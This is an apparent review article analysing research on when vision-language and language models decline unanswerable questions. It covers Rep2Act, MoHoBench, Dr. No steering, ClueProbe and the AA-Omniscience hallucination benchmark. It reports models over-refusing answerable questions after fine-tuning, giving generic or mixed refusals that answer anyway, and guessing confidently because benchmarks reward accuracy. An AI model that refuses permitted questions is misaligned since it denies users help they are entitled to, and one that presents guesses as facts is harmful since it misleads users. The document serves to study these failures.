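At test time, the system takes a weighted average of two estimates of the probability that the question is answerable, one from the routing head and one from the token scores. With equal weights, estimates of 30% from the routing head and 60% from the token scores average to 45%. This is below the fixed threshold of 50%, so the system inserts U and the model explains what is missing. The 3B model uses equal weights, while the 7B model gives the routing head a weight of 0.15.

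The training data consists of the 1,226 VAD-R questions, 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz.

### What the training gained and lost

He and Chen's main measure, *action accuracy*, is the share of questions on which a model makes the right choice between answering and declining, whether or not its answers are correct. Rep2Act raised it from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model.

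Much of this gain was available without training. When He and Chen asked the untrained models whether each question was answerable, the 3B model was right 74.7% of the time and the 7B model 83.4%. LVLM-LP also classified questions almost as accurately as Rep2Act for the 7B model, at 87.3% compared with 88.3%, a difference of three questions out of 300.

Rep2Act explains what is missing better than LVLM-LP does. After LVLM-LP classifies a question as unanswerable, it inserts a fixed apology and lets the unchanged model generate a reason, which is often wrong. In one example, the question was about the number on a distant blue billboard. LVLM-LP's response was that there was no billboard in the picture, while Rep2Act's was that the billboard was too far away to read, so a user would know to move closer.

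The trained 3B model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13.3%, but answered 86.7% of the answerable ones, down from 100%. By the formula above, this trade-off is worthwhile on a balanced test at any penalty above 0.18. If 5% of questions are unanswerable, the break-even penalty could be as high as 3.5.

In the paper's conclusion, He and Chen say that Rep2Act does not cause excessive refusal, citing three standard sets of image questions on which scores fell by less than one point. But on those sets they used only the token scores and ignored the routing head. For the 3B model, they therefore tested a different system from the one that declined 13.3% of VAD-R's answerable questions.

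They also trained the 3B model without some of the losses. All versions kept the routing loss.

| Added losses | Action accuracy | Responses consistent with the routing token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither margin nor contrastive | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| Margin only | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive only | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 99.3% |

With the margin loss alone, the model contradicted its own routing token in 11% of responses. The contrastive loss nearly eliminated these contradictions, which helps explain why the two losses work better together. The smaller differences in this table may not be reliable, because with 300 questions a score of 86% has a sampling error of about four points either way, and Ahmed and colleagues' experiments showed that changing only the random seed can change abstention considerably.

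### Rep2Act on other tests

Rep2Act's gains mostly disappeared on questions from other sources. On TUBench, with no hint that declining was allowed, the 3B model's action accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. AUROC was 0.572 there, compared with 0.930 on VAD-R. On UNK-VQA, where declining every question would have scored 53.8%, action accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.4%.

He and Chen emphasize a better result with TUBench's official prompts, which tell the model that a question may be unanswerable. They measured the F1 score for detecting such questions, which is high only if a model flags most of them and few answerable ones. Rep2Act scored 53.3 on average, compared with 29.6 for the untrained model, 52.2 for GPT-4o and 53.5 for GPT-4o mini. However, He and colleagues had already shown that calling every question unanswerable scores 65.4, more than any of these models.

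The improvement was also uneven across image types. F1 rose from 19.0 to 62.2 on tables and from 7.0 to 42.1 on code. On photographs, the images most like VAD-R's, F1 slipped from 69.1 to 68.6 and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. The untrained model already did fairly well on photographs once the prompt mentioned unanswerable questions, so Rep2Act had less to improve.

### Does the model "know" that evidence is missing?

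He and Chen describe the model as having a latent awareness that a question is unanswerable. The best evidence for this is models' responses to the judgement prompt. If a model can report that a question can't be answered from a photograph, it can use the relevant information, at least when asked to.

The hidden-state analysis is weaker evidence, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties of sentences that the language models could not have used for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing.

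Vision-language models carry a lot of such unused information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states could also recover the sphere's size and material and the colours of background objects, although the question concerned none of these.

He and Chen's probe may therefore detect something that merely accompanies missing evidence. Over half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions concern details that are too small or too low in resolution. A hidden state that encodes the size of the object being asked about would separate many of these questions from the answerable ones, even if the model never assessed whether it could see enough. The text-only and image-only checks can't rule this out, because identifying the object and its size requires both the text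 and the image.

A stronger test would change the signal itself, as Ferrando and colleagues did with known and unknown names. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did this for text-only models that had to answer from a passage. Adding an unanswerability direction to the hidden states made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. For vision-language models, *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports causal evidence of a similar signal in tests on videos that stop before the outcome is clear.

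He and Chen did not run this kind of test, but one of their experiments comes close. They trained the 3B model to give each question the same answerability score under the direct prompt as under the judgement prompt. Adding this to training on the routing token and reference response raised action accuracy from 76.7% to 77.3%, a difference of two questions. The small gain suggests that the score along this direction has little effect on whether the model answers.

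The October 2026 study of InstructBLIP by Kim and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Masking the relevant object lowered the model's confidence, but the size of the drop did not indicate whether a question was answerable (see the section on VizWiz). The team also trained probes on the model's internal vectors for 7,000 UNK-VQA questions. A probe on the image vectors reached an AUROC of 0.521, and one on the question vectors 0.511. A larger probe scored 0.772 on its training questions but only 0.515 on new ones, so it had mostly memorised examples.

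These results don't directly contradict He and Chen's. InstructBLIP is an older model, and its image vectors come from the component that feeds the language model, whereas He and Chen found their signal in the language model's later layers. The masking experiment is also limited because the software found a usable object to mask in only 54.7% of cases. But Rep2Act also did poorly on UNK-VQA, with an AUROC of 0.577, even though it uses a newer model and reads the later layers. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter as much as the model.

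UNK-VQA covers several kinds of failure, including confusing questions and questions with many possible answers. The direction found on VAD-R may reflect small or hidden details in photographs rather than missing evidence in general. Developers who want to use such a signal should test it on the kinds of questions their users ask.

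## MoHoBench and Dr. No: does a refusal show that the model noticed?

He and Chen found models that could report missing evidence when asked about it but answered the original question anyway. A model can also make the opposite error and decline without noticing that anything is missing. The prompt may have encouraged refusal, training may have made the model refuse habitually, or the request may have looked harmful. A refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

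### MoHoBench's four kinds of question

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, tested 28 vision-language models on 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. None of the questions has an answer in its image, so the benchmark treats declining as the right response every time. A picture of elephants by the water illustrates the four kinds:

- *Context-dependent* questions need information from outside the image, such as why the elephants have gathered there.
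- *False-premise* questions assume something the image contradicts, such as a blizzard.
- *Subjective or philosophical* questions ask for a judgement, such as whether the scene suggests that all living things are connected.
- *Vague* questions refer to something unclear, such as "the thing".

On average, the models declined 21.3% of the questions, with rates from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 90B. Model size explained little of the difference. The average would probably have been higher on unfiltered questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only those that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

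GPT-4o also rated the reasons models gave for each refusal from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 3 means the model gave no reason, and 4 to 6 means the reason was vague or didn't fit the image. The average was 6.09, and Llama 3.2 90B, which declined most often, scored lowest.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of InternVL2.5-8B from 13.1% to 95.7%, but the average rating of its reasons fell from 5.1 to 3.3. By contrast, after direct preference optimization (DPO), the 2-billion-parameter version declined 89.5% of the questions and gave slightly better reasons than before.

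### Do subjective questions test vision?

Subjective or philosophical questions are the largest group, at almost a third of the benchmark, and they fit neither of the two boundaries. If someone asks whether a photograph of a railway platform evokes nostalgia, neither a better model nor another photograph would settle the question. It also isn't clear that a model should decline to answer. It could point out the old clock and the brickwork and say that some people would find them nostalgic, without misleading anyone.

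An experiment with degraded images also suggests that subjective questions test something other than vision. Zhu and colleagues lowered the contrast of 250 images, which darkened them and hid detail. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate fell for subjective questions but rose for the other three kinds. If models declined subjective questions because they could not see enough, hiding detail should have made them decline more. However, adding random noise to the images generally lowered the overall refusal rate, so refusals on the rest of the benchmark don't reliably increase when images are harder to see either.

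Subjective questions strongly affect the overall score. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) tested three open models on 900 MoHoBench questions kept out of training. Without added instructions, the models declined only 1.3% to 6.2% of the subjective questions. Excluding the subjective questions raises the refusal rate from 14% to 20% for InternVL3-2B, from 27% to 39% for InternVL3-8B and from 35% to 49% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

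### Sorting refusals by their stated reason

Suresh and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.5, give each response one of four labels:

- An *attempted answer* commits to an answer, even a hedged one.
- An *evidence-based refusal* says that the image doesn't show enough, or that the question has a false premise, an unclear reference or no visual answer.
- A *safety-based refusal* describes the request as harmful.
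- A *generic refusal* gives neither reason.

A separate flag marks *mixed* responses, which contain both a refusal and an attempt to answer. If a model is asked whether a train is waiting behind the photographer, "The photograph doesn't show that" would be an evidence-based refusal, "I can't help with that" would be a generic one, and "I can't tell, but the track is empty" would be a mixed response.

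The researchers then added one of three instructions to the prompt. The evidence-aware instruction told the model to refuse if the image contained too little evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction told it to refuse requests that should not be answered, without specifying which ones. The safety instruction told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, so the safety instruction served as a control. The table shows refusal rates with the instruction placed before and after the question.

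| Model | No instruction | Evidence-aware: before / after | General: before / after | Safety: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% / 33.3% | 55.3% / 47.0% | 27.1% / 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% / 57.3% | 57.4% / 45.0% | 32.9% / 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% / 79.9% | 56.2% / 62.0% | 33.1% / 32.3% |

The evidence-aware and general instructions raised refusal rates by 18 to 45 points. The general instruction doesn't mention evidence, yet it increased evidence-based refusals by 15 to 29 points. The models gave that reason without being prompted to, which suggests they had at least partly detected what was missing.

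But when the safety instruction came before the question, it also raised evidence-based refusals in the smallest model by 7 points. Merely mentioning refusal seems to make that model refuse more often and then give a reason that suits the question. Safety-based refusals did not exceed 2.4% of responses in any condition.

Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or declined on 14% to 24% of the questions. The image and question stayed the same, so the evidence can't explain these changes. Moving the evidence-aware instruction after the question made both InternVL models decline less often and Qwen decline more often.

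The overall refusal rate can stay nearly the same even when individual responses change. Placing the safety instruction before the question lowered Qwen's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 6.3% of its responses changed from answers to refusals and 7.9% changed from refusals to answers.

### Training that produces refusals and answers at once

Post-training had a larger effect than any instruction. Suresh and colleagues used four methods to train each model on 10,000 examples. One of them, SimPO, is a form of preference optimization that doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy of itself. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate without an added instruction, then the share of mixed responses.

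| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 1.8% | 26.6% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 2.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% / 27.9% | 90.3% / 17.1% | 94.9% / 17.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% / 33.2% | 87.3% / 13.4% | 94.2% / 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.4% / 2.1% | 31.1% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% / 2.8% | 27.7% / 1.7% | 38.9% / 2.6% |

When the evidence-aware instruction was added, the share of mixed responses after supervised fine-tuning reached 31% in the smallest model. A user who reads "this can't be determined from the image" followed by an answer may well rely on the answer. But even if every mixed response counts as a failure, fine-tuning without the instruction raised the share of questions this model cleanly declined from at most 14% to at least 60%.

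The judge labelled 48 of the smallest model's 125 refusals as generic before fine-tuning, and all of its refusals as evidence-based afterwards. This may show only that the model learned a standard way to phrase a refusal, because the label depends on which reason a response gives. The ratings in MoHoBench also depend on whether the reason makes sense for the image, and they fell after supervised fine-tuning.

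### Shifting hidden states towards refusal

For the third manipulation, Suresh and colleagues left the models' weights and prompts unchanged. As with the probes described earlier, they took the difference between two average hidden states, here for questions a model had declined and questions it had answered. They balanced the two sets by kind of question, so that the difference would not just separate false premises from philosophy. During generation, they shifted the hidden state h along this direction v:

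h′ = h + α v/|v|

Dividing v by its length means α alone sets the size of the shift. If v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and an α of 6 adds (3.6, 4.8).

The shift raised refusal rates by 1 to 15 points across the three models and seven prompt conditions. In some of these conditions, the researchers also tried a random direction and one computed from shuffled labels, and neither reliably raised refusals. The original direction therefore affects whether a model declines.

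However, it is a weak control. In InternVL3-8B, a shift nearly three times the distance between the two averages added at most 6 points. If this direction captured most of what makes the model decline, the effect should have been much larger. Lavi and colleagues' steering of text-only models was far more effective.

### A check that almost any model would pass

To test whether the models would still respond to ordinary requests, Suresh and colleagues asked every trained model to describe each of 176 images, and none refused. Each steered model received 704 description requests and also refused none.

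Asking a model to describe an image is a weak check on over-abstention, because the request can always be answered with some description and is worded nothing like a MoHoBench question. A model could learn to decline every question that begins with "why" and still pass.

On 650 questions from MMMU, post-training changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. The largest drop came from supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, which lost 42 correct answers and gained 28. We can't tell from these counts how many of the 42 it lost by declining. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no answerable questions matched to the unanswerable ones. Without them, we can't calculate the penalty at which the extra refusals would be worthwhile.

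### Dr. No: steering with a gate

Shifting the hidden states for every question by the same amount can make a model decline answerable questions too. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, a November 2026 paper, make the size of the shift depend on the question. They use a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states into separate features, and leave the answering model, LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters, unchanged:

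1. The model answers 5,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions about images and 20,000 altered ones that have no valid answer. "Unanswerable" is always one of the options.
2. The researchers keep the altered questions for which the model picked "Unanswerable" and the ordinary ones it got right.
3. They look for features that are much more active in one group than in the other. The top three on each side become the *abstention features* and the *commitment features*.
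4. The steering vector is the sum of the three abstention directions minus the sum of the three commitment directions, each scaled to the same length, multiplied by a strength α.
5. For a new question, a gate g between 0 and 1 scales this vector before it is added to the hidden states of the prompt.

The gate depends on u, the average activity of the abstention features at the end of the prompt:

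g = 1/(1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

The threshold τ is halfway between the two groups' average activities, and T is a quarter of the difference between those averages. Suppose activity averages 20 on questions the model declined and 4 on those it answered. Then τ is 12 and T is 4. A new question with an activity of 20 gets 88% of the full shift, one at 12 gets half, and one at 4 gets 12%.

The gate thus amplifies a signal the model already produces. If the abstention features stay inactive when evidence is missing, steering adds little, so the method can't compensate when the model fails to detect the missing evidence.

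### Where gated steering helps

Hasanov and colleagues compared Dr. No with confidence thresholds on UNK-VQA and MM-UPD, the two sets of altered questions described earlier. For MM-UPD, the table shows *dual accuracy*, which counts a pair of questions as correct only if the model answers the original and declines the altered version. Predictive entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

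| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable correct / unanswerable declined | Wrong image | Unrelated options | Correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% / 33.2% | 53.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Prompt that asks for abstention | 6.1% / 93.8% | 52.3% | 50.5% | 37.7% |
| P(True) threshold | 30.4% / 48.5% | 54.9% | 47.8% | 38.7% |
| Predictive entropy threshold | 29.0% / 49.8% | 54.4% | 49.4% | 40.3% |
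| Dr. No | 31.5% / 50.3% | 57.6% | 45.5% | 30.2% |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No beats both thresholds on both measures, though by less than three points. Compared with no steering, it declines 17.1 points more of the unanswerable questions but loses 6.0 points of correct answers. By the formula used for VAD-R, that tradeoff is worthwhile on a balanced test at any penalty above 0.35. If only 5% of questions are unanswerable, the break-even penalty could be as high as 6.7.

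Dr. No also does best when the question doesn't match the image. It does worse than the thresholds when the options are unrelated to the question, and much worse when only the correct option is missing. In that last case, the question fits the image, but the model has to detect that its own answer is not among the options. A threshold is better suited to this because there is no obvious option for the model to assign a high probability.

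Dr. No's advantage on mismatched images may not carry over to other models. On Qwen3.5-2B, Dr. No scored 50.7% on these images, compared with 55.9% for the entropy threshold, though Dr. No was still slightly ahead on UNK-VQA.

Simpler methods come close to Dr. No on UNK-VQA. Hasanov and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of the two UNK-VQA rates, which is 38.7 for Dr. No and 35.2 without steering. Adding a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0 at its best setting, and steering the hidden states without a sparse autoencoder reached 38.2. Steering with random features reached 35.6, so the choice of features matters.

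One of the paper's robustness checks contains an apparent arithmetic error. To test whether Dr. No merely steers the model towards the word "Unanswerable", the researchers reworded the option as "The image does not provide enough information". They report that steering raised the harmonic mean from 34.8 to 38.4, but the harmonic means calculated from the accuracies printed beside these figures are 38.4 without steering and 36.4 with it. If the accuracies are right, steering made the result worse with this wording, and rewording the option on its own worked almost as well as Dr. No.

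Another limit is that steering did not help on every text-only test. On maths problems from AbstentionBench, steering Qwen3.5-2B raised the harmonic mean from 71.1 to 77.6, while the best threshold reached 76.1. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, steering lowered the harmonic mean from 61.1 to 59.9. Hasanov and colleagues suggest this is because the features describe the prompt as given, whereas a missing link between passages becomes apparent only as the model works through them.

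### ClueProbe: changing the video or the question

A more direct way to find out whether a model noticed missing evidence is to change the evidence and keep the question the same, or the reverse. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ClueProbe, a November 2026 test of 1,721 questions about 598 silent video clips. Some questions can be answered from the clip, some can't, and some are *guessable* because visible clues narrow down the answer. If a clip shows only an instrument's neck and fingers on its strings, for example, the instrument may be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.

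The table shows how often three of the ten models declined when the prompt simply asked for a brief answer based on the video.

| Question and change | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, blank video | 73.0% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| Answerable, unrelated video | 58.9% | 66.8% | 20.3% |
| Unanswerable, no change | 40.0% | 27.0% | 12.1% |
| Unanswerable, with a claim that the answer is clearly visible | 56.0% | 40.8% | 13.3% |
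| Unanswerable, with a wrong answer suggested | 65.7% | 39.0% | 0.0% |

All three models declined more often when the video was unrelated than when it showed the right scene but not the answer. TUBench reports the same pattern for photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B hardly reacted to a blank video, but when the prompt explicitly allowed a guess or a refusal, it declined 99.5% of the blank-video questions. It could therefore detect that evidence was missing but didn't act on this by default.

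The two commercial models' refusals do depend on the video. Across all the unanswerable questions, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% with the video and only 5.2% when Zhang and colleagues left it out. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 39.4% and 15.8%. This is good evidence that many of their refusals came from examining a video and not finding the answer. But both models still usually answered without the video, as models did in the tests with missing images by Asadi and colleagues.

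Changing only the question to say that the answer was clearly visible did not make the models more willing to answer. Suggesting a wrong answer in the question had a stronger effect on the open models. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted the suggestion for 19% of the unanswerable questions, and VideoLLaMA3-7B, another open model, accepted it for 71%.

ClueProbe also checks for over-abstention, which the MoHoBench experiments do not. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 questions, training it to refuse the guessable and unanswerable ones. With the prompt that allowed guesses and refusals, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose by 12.5 points to 99.2%. But it also declined 15.7% of the answerable questions, up from 2.7%, and its correct answers on them fell by 10.4 points. If answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common, this training is worthwhile when the penalty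 for a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 times the credit for a correct one. If only 5% are unanswerable, the penalty has to be more than about 3 times the credit.

The researchers then repeated the training, changing only the target for the 147 guessable questions to a hedged guess that named the visible clue. This model declined only 2.1% of the answerable questions and still declined 87.3% of the unanswerable ones. It gave an appropriate guess on 40.4% of the guessable questions, up from 1.6%. Its share of correct answers on answerable questions fell by 5.9 points, mainly because it hedged some answers it could have stated outright.

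## Deployed models: the AA-Omniscience benchmark and tests with missing inputs

Researchers can retrain an open model and see how its abstentions change. But the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini train their models in private, so outsiders have to judge these models mostly by benchmark scores and the companies' own test reports. Benchmarks may also shape training, because developers want their models to score well.

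### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that it should make errors even if the text contains none.

The proof compares producing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. The sorting test consists half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of true ones, the result is

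errors when generating ≥ 2 × errors when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the cut-off under the model and their total probability in its training text. Suppose a model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If δ is 1%, the model generates false birthdays at least 20 − 0.3 − 1 = 18.7% of the time.

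Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, but later training can change it. The bound therefore doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished model. For example, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of the tests that developers try to do well on. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including exam questions (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), maths problems and programming tasks (SWE-bench). Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair reply with invented details. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

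A developer who compares models by accuracy will choose one that guesses over an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect new hallucination tests to help little as long as the best-known leaderboards rank the guessing model higher.

The paper shows that this incentive exists, but reports no experiment in which changing a benchmark changed how a model was trained. The best evidence that the incentive matters comes from reinforcement learning, where Wei and colleagues saw abstention fall to nearly zero under a right-or-wrong reward.

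### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding to existing benchmark questions an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a target t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some school and university entrance exams use similar rules, and candidates know the penalty before they start.

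They give two reasons for stating the penalty openly. First, developers would struggle to agree on a single correct value, since the harm from an error depends on who is asking and why. Second, a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautious to be. Declining a question at 70% confidence is right if the penalty is 3 but wrong if it is 1. If the prompt states the penalty, one model could in principle do best at every setting.

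A tester can then check whether the model adjusts. At a stated target of 75%, at least three quarters of the answers it chooses to give should be correct, and at 90% at least nine tenths. (The preprint's description of this ideal accidentally reverses it, calling for "I don't know" when confidence is above the target.)

Stating a penalty or threshold in the instruction doesn't seem to be enough, since neither the leading models in the team's 2026 paper nor the small ones in Moon's tests handled it well. A model that scores poorly on such a test may misjudge its chance of being right, or it may judge that chance well but fail to apply the threshold. The second problem at least seems fixable, since Arora and colleagues trained models to follow different levels of caution.

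Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has limits. It treats all errors alike, so it penalises a date that is wrong by one day as much as one that is wrong by a century. It also leaves little room for hedged or partial answers, or for asking the user a question. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

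### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, built a benchmark around a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Every question has an answer and none involves an image, so the benchmark concerns only the intrinsic boundary.

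An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, and rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. Error rates on the benchmark are therefore much higher than a user would see on everyday questions.

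The models answer from memory, without search. The prompt states that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify how much better. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, "25" is partly correct if the right answer is 24.8.

Writing c, p, i and a for the numbers of replies in these four groups, the benchmark has three measures:

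accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score uses the scoring rule from the background section with a penalty of 1, the same trade-off as in TruthRL's reward. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers were wrong.

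A model that declines every question gets a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty for an error to 0.5. But the high rank isn't really a fault in the measure. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, declining every question was better than what 33 of the models did on these questions.

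### From 5 points to 67

In November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The table shows the leading models, and a few others, from then until December 2026. All figures except the net score are percentages, and those marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

| Date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
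| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | ≈31 | 48 | 4.8 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39 | ≈49 | 81 | ≈−10 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | ≈22 | 26 | ≈−6 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ≈55 | ≈22 | 50 | 33 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ≈46 | ≈20 | 36 | 26 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ≈57 | ≈37 | 86 | 20 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | ≈12 | ≈57 | 67 |

Artificial Analysis's launch post for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that the most knowledgeable models did not lead the ranking because they guessed too often. For example, GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but also gave about 18 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

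The same pattern appeared again in spring 2026. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, the newsletter writer karozieminski noted GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate and recommended Claude Opus 4.7 for facts and GPT-5.5 for code. Whether that advice is good depends on how much a wrong answer matters. GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.7 but about 17 more wrong ones, so it was the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about 0.65 times the credit for a correct one. The penalty is surely higher than that for checking legal citations.

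Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 65% accuracy by August. Its successor, Fable 5.1, then scored 66% at one of its settings. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on version 1.1, so its gain over Fable 5.1's 66% probably understates how much the model improved.

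Models memorising the questions is unlikely to explain the rise. A tenth of the questions are public and the rest are private. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, the average net score on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. A single model could have trained on the public questions without changing the average much, but widespread training on them would have produced a larger difference.

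### The leader's score, worked through

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. At its highest setting, the model answers 79 of every 100 questions correctly. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12 wrongly. It declines the other 9 or gets them partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

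That is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's 48% a year earlier, although the older model gave far more wrong answers. Claude 4.1 Opus got about 46% of the questions it chose to answer wrong, compared with about 13% for Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate rose because its denominator shrank. The more a model knows, the harder the questions it still gets wrong, and it may have more trouble recognising that these are beyond its knowledge.

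The net score has the opposite problem, since it mostly measures knowledge. If Fable 5.2 had instead got all 9 questions it declined or answered partially wrong, it would have 79 correct and 21 wrong answers, for a net score of 58. Its abstentions and partial answers therefore contribute at most 9 of its 67 points.

Some of those abstentions may be safety refusals, which would count as "not attempted" just like admissions of ignorance. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic runs a filter that checks each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a tester uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface, a flagged prompt gets a refusal unless the tester has arranged for another Claude model to answer. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2's score with the label "Default Fallback", so a different model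 may have answered some of the questions.

### Why a rate of 4% isn't enough

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate on the current benchmark, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone, comes next at 8%. By this measure alone, it is far better than Fable 5.2 at handling questions it can't answer.

But a model can reach a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything, and a program that always printed "I don't know" would get 0%. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 5% of the questions and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It gives 5 correct and 7.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, so most of its answers are wrong and its net score is −2.6. The lowest rate before version 1.1 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model.

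Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate suit applications with a search tool, because the system can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

The published scores put an upper limit on Gemini 4's accuracy. If its accuracy is A per cent, its net score is A − 0.04 × (100 − A). The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Gemini 4 scores at most 64 and its accuracy is at most about 66%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Gemini 4 at two possible levels of accuracy. The last column gives the penalty above which Gemini 4 would be the better choice.

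| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Better than Fable 5.2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 4, if 65% accurate | 65 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 64 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4, if 40% accurate | 40 | 2.4 | 57.6 | 38 | 4.1 |

Even at 40%, Gemini 4 would be the safer model for a question about drug doses, where the harm from an error might be ten times the benefit of a correct answer. For someone settling an argument about history, Fable 5.2 is better in both cases.

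Neither the rate nor the net score measures how well Gemini 4 picks the questions it declines. If it is 65% accurate, it leaves up to about 34 of every 100 questions unanswered. It may be unable to answer any of them, or it may be able to answer half correctly. Finding out would require asking those questions again and insisting on an answer. Experiments that measure over-abstention directly do this, but AA-Omniscience does not.

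The drop from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 50% to Gemini 4's 4% took about half a year. The questions changed in between, but the drop still suggests that how often a model guesses depends heavily on its training. The first round of tests also suggested this, since open models with more parameters had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates.

### When a newer model abstains less

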